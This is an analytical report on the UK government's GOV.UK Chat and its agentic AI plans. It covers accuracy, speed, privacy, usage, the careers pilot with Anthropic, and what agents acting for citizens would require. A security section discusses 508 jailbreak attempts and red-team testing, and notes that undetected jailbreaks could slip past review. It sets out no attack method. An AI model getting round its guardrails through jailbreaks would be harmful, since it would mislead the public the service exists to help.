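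The figures are also almost the same as in 2023, when the chatbot ran on a much weaker model. The samples are too small to rule out a change, but they contain no evidence that the gain in accuracy has made users happier.

Slow answers may be part of the reason. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, although the launch press release describes its answers as instant. GDS tested four speeds with 144 people and found that faster answers increased satisfaction. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the rest is still being written, as many chatbots do, but it would have to redesign some of its guardrails.

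Pilot users said that the chatbot saved them time, sometimes by sparing them a phone call. In 2024 GDS said that it had not compared the prototype with the website's search because its search metrics were unsuitable. The later web pilot included 99 usability tests, each with five timed tasks. According to DSIT's record, research from that pilot found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing alone but "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Users found it a better starting point for exploring a topic because it draws on several pages. The evidence that it saves time is therefore good for people who would otherwise click through menus, but weak for those who would use the search box.

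### Security tests and the 508 jailbreaks

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and says its guardrails stopped all of them, but it doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If the count came from the automatic check on questions, a perfect result would be almost guaranteed, because any attack the check missed would not appear in the total.

The guardrail on answers might have blocked the responses to some undetected jailbreak attempts, and staff could have caught others when they read conversations. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, under 5% of the total, and also reviewed the 2,135 questions that survey respondents had asked. Even if those sets didn't overlap, more than 20,000 questions were in neither set. A successful jailbreak among them could have gone unnoticed, so "508 detected, none known to have succeeded" would be a safer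 summary.

AISI and the government's AI incubator also carried out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. Anthropic helped with the guardrails and the red teaming, according to Parallel Parliament. AISI's red teaming and a separate IT security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but both came with a warning, according to DSIT, that nobody can guarantee every jailbreak will fail. AISI does not appear to have published the number or type of attacks it tried.

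### Privacy and energy

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s October 2025 privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, says that Anthropic does not receive users' questions. GDS runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, inside Amazon cloud accounts that GDS controls. Amazon and Google, whose software GDS uses for analysis, process the data in the EU. The notice was written for the iPhone test, so some details may have changed since.

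Users must consent before they start. GDS keeps their conversations for 12 months, even if they regret what they typed and clear the history on their phone. When GDS launched the chatbot, it said that the system filters out any personal information users provide, but the privacy notice says some may get past the filters. A pattern-matching filter can recognise an email address, but it would have trouble with a sentence about someone's illness or divorce.

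When a reader complained that a general LLM was "huge overkill" for this job, Dub replied that GDS uses LLMs only where necessary and prefers smaller models where possible. He gave no figures for energy use. In the published design, an ordinary question needs at least four LLM calls: to check the question, route it, write the answer and check the answer. The October 2025 record lists only Claude Sonnet 4 for these tasks, so the smaller models may have come later.

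### Use since launch

In the seven weeks between the quiet release and the official launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS reported the same level of performance as in the app pilot. The users were about 1.4% of the registered app users Trendall counted in May, but GDS had not publicised the chatbot and people had to opt in, so this share is a poor guide to eventual demand.

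Ministers hope that the chatbot will relieve call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day. GOV.UK Chat was handling about 300 questions a day, so its total for seven weeks was roughly 15% of the calls that one of those centres takes in a day. The launch press release cites unnamed research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even if that estimate is right, it applies only to callers who have the app and think to try the chatbot.

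The government doesn't appear to have published figures showing a fall in calls. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers the weeks up to the quiet release, does not mention GOV.UK Chat and says that outcome measures are still being set up. In June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the roadmap for lacking overall metrics to judge delivery. To show an effect, departments would need to compare the number of calls before and after the launch and allow for other causes, such as tax deadlines.

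Newer usage figures are also missing. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still calls the tool experimental and does not give the number of users or questions. The next improvement it describes is helping people ask a first question, especially those with little or no experience of AI.

Plans for the website have become vaguer over time. In December 2025 GDS intended to make the chatbot widely available across GOV.UK. In March 2026 it planned to start testing ways to do this later in the year, and by May it said only that it would "explore" the idea "in the future". The August post gives no date, and GDS does not appear to have announced a public web test since. The technical manual *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes a web version that departments use for testing.

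## From answering to acting: the careers pilot and the plans for agents

GOV.UK Chat can explain how to change the address on a driving licence, but the user still has to make the change. In August 2025, seven months before the chatbot reached app users, ministers announced plans for AI agents that would carry out such tasks for people.

In a press release dated 16 August, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, the UK government invited AI companies to help build agents that could fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. Careers help for young people would come first. If that worked, the government would try other events such as moving home, when an agent could update someone's digital driving licence and register them with a new GP and to vote in the right constituency. Using the agents would be optional, and a national rollout could start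 in late 2027. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Britain could be "the first country in the world to use AI agents at scale".

DSIT had earlier hoped to move faster. In its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a March notice to suppliers, it planned a pilot in 2025/26 for people aged 16 to 34, then an agentic GOV.UK Chat for all users in 2026/27. It promised a go/no-go decision between stages, and the August plan kept that principle.

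### How DSIT chose Anthropic

DSIT opened the competition on 18 August and closed it on 12 September. The tender notice, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), valued the contract at £0 and said DSIT would choose the winner by technical evaluation. The work would run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), by the trade association techUK, called it a "pro-bono pilot with clear pathway to production deployment". techUK expected DSIT to pay for later contracts in areas such as security, accessibility and testing.

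Asking companies to work for free reduced the number that could compete, as techUK acknowledged. DSIT had also aimed its March notice at companies with their own LLMs, and warned consultancies and integration firms that they would need a partner. It still marked both notices as particularly suitable for small businesses and voluntary organisations, although few of them could provide the government with a team of AI engineers for a year without payment.

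The government announced its partnership with Anthropic on 27 January 2026 in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. According to Anthropic, the assistant was to give jobseekers personalised career advice, help them find training and direct them to the right services. It would also remember earlier conversations, so people would not have to start again on each visit.

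Anthropic described the project as one of the first major outcomes of its 2025 memorandum with DSIT. There seems to be no public record of how many companies bid or how their proposals scored, so outsiders can't judge whether the earlier relationship helped Anthropic win. In March 2026 DSIT's procurement record contained no award notice, though a contract worth £0 may not have needed one. Neither side mentioned a payment to Anthropic in its announcement. The company probably worked for free, as the tender proposed, but it isn't clear who paid to run Claude.

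Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside GDS staff so that the government could "independently maintain the system". The government had already said it would own the product. In practice, independence would mean GDS could change the assistant's instructions, data connections and tests without Anthropic's help. GDS would still need Anthropic for Claude, unless the team built the assistant to work with other models.

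Users were to have "full control over their data", including what the assistant remembered, and could opt out at any time. Anthropic did not describe the controls.

### What the careers assistant did

The most detailed public account comes from GDS's AI Studio, a design team that Bartwicki's *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio* describes as part of a programme on agents for the public. According to Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, the studio's careers prototype began with a conversation in which it asked about a person's goals and constraints and worked out how far they had got in deciding. One intended user was a 17-year-old choosing between university and an apprenticeship, who would otherwise have to piece together advice from several organisations.

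The prototype matched each user's answers against data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust (a youth charity) and O*NET, an American database of occupations. It searched this material by meaning, much as GOV.UK Chat searches guidance, then described suitable careers and produced a step-by-step plan for each user. American job descriptions may not match British qualifications and entry routes, and Rodger doesn't discuss how the team handled this.

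The designers had to decide how chatty the assistant should be and how to make its recommendations useful enough that people would want them. They tried different combinations of prompts, screen components and agents, and built the prototypes in working code because drawings of screens could not show how much the generated text varied. They had not yet solved the harder problem of how to make a plan adapt to each user's difficulties.

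GDS tested the prototype with 16 to 24 year olds looking for help with their careers. Rodger does not say how many took part. She calls the first signals "very positive" and quotes one person, who said that the prototype "feels completely personalised to me" and gave them enough practical steps to try. A single favourable quotation, chosen by the team that built the product, is very weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the advice was right or helped anyone find work.

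Rodger doesn't mention Anthropic or call this research a pilot, so she may be describing an earlier version than the one the company helped to build. In late January the government expected a pilot to begin "later this year". But according to Parallel Parliament, the minister Ian Murray told an MP on 16 March that it was under way and would be "concluding soon". If both statements were accurate, most of the pilot took place within about seven weeks.

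The MP had asked about user satisfaction, call centre volumes and accuracy. Murray replied that the Government Digital Service (GDS) would evaluate the concept afterwards and consider accuracy and value in its final report. As of early December 2026, GDS does not appear to have published that report. The November version of its roadmap describes the pilot in the past tense, with only the general statement that it "helped understand" how an assistant could support young people. *New interactions for GOV.UK* lists the AI Studio's posts from May, and the list includes no evaluation either.

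Even a favourable evaluation might not show much about whether agents can safely act for people. DSIT had wanted the pilot to cover "action taking", but the prototype Rodger describes asked questions, recommended careers and wrote plans, and she does not report that it submitted anything to anyone.

### A chatbot that avoids advice and an assistant that gives it

The careers assistant's main purpose was to give advice, which GDS designed GOV.UK Chat to avoid. DSIT also calls GOV.UK Chat's answers "personalised", but they are based on the user's question and published guidance, while the careers assistant was designed to gather information about the user first.

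There is a reasonable case for treating careers advice differently from answers about benefits and other entitlements. A young person can discuss a suggested career with a parent or teacher before acting on it, while someone wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit may lose the money. But careers advice is harder to check, because experts can compare an answer about childcare with the published rules, and GOV.UK has no such rules for which career suits a particular 17-year-old.

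If GDS merged the products, as DSIT proposed in March 2025, it would have to resolve the difference. In *Actions, skills and modes*, Kowalczyk describes one possibility, an experimental agent that changes its behaviour with the subject. It might explore options freely with someone planning for a first child, but switch to a "careful compliance mode", with extra verification, for someone planning retirement. The work is at an early stage, and Kowalczyk gives no results on how reliably the agent picks the right mode.

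### The separate "AI work assistant"

In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced another AI tool for jobseekers, which is easy to confuse with the GDS pilot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs jobcentres, was to try it for three months. The tool would help people with career development and job applications at any hour. Starmer called it a "job centre in your pocket", according to The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a Downing Street release. The Guardian's *Have you used the UK government’s new jobs AI tool?* calls it the "AI work assistant".

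The government does not seem to have published a description of the tool, so it is unclear which model the tool uses or whether it includes any of GDS's work. The tool came from a different department, almost three months after Murray said the GDS pilot was about to finish.

DWP has also been building a larger jobs and careers service, which the UK government planned to launch in England in October 2026. The government's *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026) describes a service that would combine 24-hour digital support with human help where needed. It would also show DWP what people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had done to find work and whether they were meeting their commitments. Claimants might be less frank with a careers assistant if the department that pays their benefit could see the results.

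GDS's own review of AI projects across government, *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), found that departments were repeatedly doing similar work in parallel.

### Three meanings of "agentic"

The government has used the word "agentic" for products that would do quite different things for someone moving home. The first example below is the government's own, and the others apply its descriptions of the careers pilot and of GOV.UK Chat's next version to the same move.

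| Meaning | Where it appears | What it would do for someone moving home | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for a person | August 2025 announcement | Update their driving licence, register them with a GP and register them to vote | Possible rollout from late 2027 |
| Personal guidance over several steps | Careers pilot | Ask about the move, then write a plan that the person carries out | Pilot finished, no release date |
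| Repeated internal steps to improve an answer | "Agentic answers" in GOV.UK Chat | Search again if the first results leave out council tax, ask a follow-up question, then give a fuller answer | Planned for March 2027 |

The agentic answers would change how GOV.UK Chat finds and writes information, but they would not change anyone's records. GDS promises that they will be better and faster. Extra searches normally add time, so the gain in speed presumably comes mostly from showing the start of an answer early. GOV.UK Chat cannot do this now because it checks the whole draft first.

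GDS also says the new architecture will let it add more agentic features over time. Its AI Studio and the GOV.UK Chat team have been testing what Kowalczyk calls a "ReAct" agent, which plans a step, takes it, and uses the result to decide what to do next. The same loop could search a web page or, if GDS gave it the necessary access, change an address. The March 2027 release may therefore be a technical step towards agents that act, but it would not deliver what ministers described in August 2025.

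For the same month, the roadmap also lists early research into a "government mailbox" for official letters. It gives no date for an agent that completes tasks for the public.

### What an agent needs before it can act

An agent must confirm that the person asking it to change a driving licence is the licence holder, whereas someone can tell a chatbot that they have moved without proving who they are. GOV.UK One Login can verify identities, but that isn't enough when someone acts for another person, as people often do for a child or an elderly parent. Downs interviewed carers, advisers and other helpers for *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* and concluded that agents must support people acting for others. The agent would then need evidence of both people's identities and of the helper's authority to act.

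It would also need access to each organisation's systems. DVLA handles driving licences, the health service handles GP registration, and local authorities handle council tax and the electoral register. Bartwicki reports that the AI Studio has built prototypes that connect to government APIs, which let one computer system request data from another or send it changes. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, Kowalczyk describes another experiment, in which GDS gave an agent a map of government services and how they relate to each other. If someone had moved and wanted to update their licence, the agent could do that first and then offer related tasks. If they didn't know where to start, it could update their address across government and then list the remaining tasks. Kowalczyk acknowledges that some of these services do not exist yet.

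Consent is more complicated than a single tick box. Downs's *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?* proposes keeping private planning separate from official action. A user could discuss moving house in a space that stays on their phone. Before anything happened, a separate screen would show the information they were about to share with GOV.UK, and they would swipe to confirm. This is a sensible design, but one swipe could approve several tasks with different consequences. The promised control over the assistant's memory would not help much afterwards, because deleting a conversation would not remove a new address from DVLA's records.

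Users also need to see what the agent has done. Further designs in Downs's *How might AI agents make work visible?* break the work into tasks, each with a status, an explanation of the consequences and, where needed, a way to cancel. That would help a person follow the progress of their move. To settle a dispute, the government would also need a reliable record of what the user asked for, what they approved and what the agent sent.

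Cancelling a task before the agent submits it is much easier than reversing it later. DVLA can correct a wrong address, but the new licence may already have gone to a stranger. If someone learns only after an election that their registration failed, they have already missed the chance to vote in it. The AI Studio's posts describe confirmation and cancellation, but not how a user would get several organisations to reverse a mistake.

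Errors also accumulate over a series of tasks. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each of five tasks correctly, and the errors were independent, it would complete all five only 59% of the time. At 98% per task, the figure would be 90%. GDS hasn't published success rates for agents, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest an accuracy rate acceptable for a chatbot could be far too low for an agent.

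Someone must also be liable when an agent gets something wrong. In Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*, the ethicist Sven Nyholm argues that public administration requires human beings because chatbots "cannot be accountable for what they do". That doesn't rule out agents, because a department can take responsibility for its software as it does for its staff. But the government has not said publicly who would compensate a person for an agent's mistake. GDS's idea of passing users from GOV.UK Chat to a department's own agent would make it harder to decide who is liable, because either agent might have caused the error.

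### The case for agents, and the objections

Kyle argued that agents could save people hours of dealing with separate parts of government and help them find better careers. Kowalczyk adds that people would no longer need to understand how government is organised. This would help someone who has just moved, or whose parent has died, and who may not know which offices to contact.

Biometric Update reports that users of Diia.AI, the assistant in Ukraine's government services platform, can already ask for an income certificate and receive it in their account. GDS took inspiration from Diia.AI for its plan to hand users over to departments' agents. However, issuing a certificate is much easier than handling a move, because it draws on one existing record and doesn't change it.

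Much of the benefit may also come from connecting departments, with or without an LLM. An ordinary online form that sent a new address to every relevant office would save people the same repetition and behave more predictably. Estonia's government chatbots use older language technology, which handles subtle requests less well but is less likely to give misleading answers. An LLM would most help people who can't say which service they need.

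Critics of the August plan warned that agents could also flood employers with irrelevant job applications, LBC reported. Claire McCartney of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the professional body for human resources, told The Telegraph that AI tools could be "a useful aid for jobseekers" when used appropriately. Responding to the DWP tool in June 2026, the CIPD stressed that people furthest from work still need face-to-face support. The Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI*, which describes a literature review and consultation with 22 organisations, called for more evidence on what role AI should play in career guidance. GDS could add to this evidence by publishing its evaluation.

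The savings are also in doubt. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area*, argue that automating contact with the public brings fewer improvements than departments expect, and that departments would do better to look for them in back-office work. Both work for Baringa, a consultancy that advises government on these questions, so they have a commercial interest in where it spends. Even if they are right, Kyle's main claim could still hold, because an agent could save citizens time without saving departments money.

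The government has answered most worries by saying that agents will be optional and that it will test them in stages. Kyle promised that the project would move to each new stage only if the agents proved safe and reliable. However, the government has not published the standard agents must meet at each stage or the results of the first pilot, so the public can't check whether it is keeping that promise.

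The government now looks unlikely to roll out anything like the moving-home agent in late 2027. The contract in the tender notice could run until April 2027 at the latest, and a national service would probably need another paid contract. In its June review, GDS found that moving AI projects beyond pilots was "slow and resource intensive", because teams struggled to show value early, buy what they needed and make data usable. It said it would concentrate on fewer, larger projects, and gave AI tutoring and medical diagnosis as examples, but did not mention the GOV.UK assistant.
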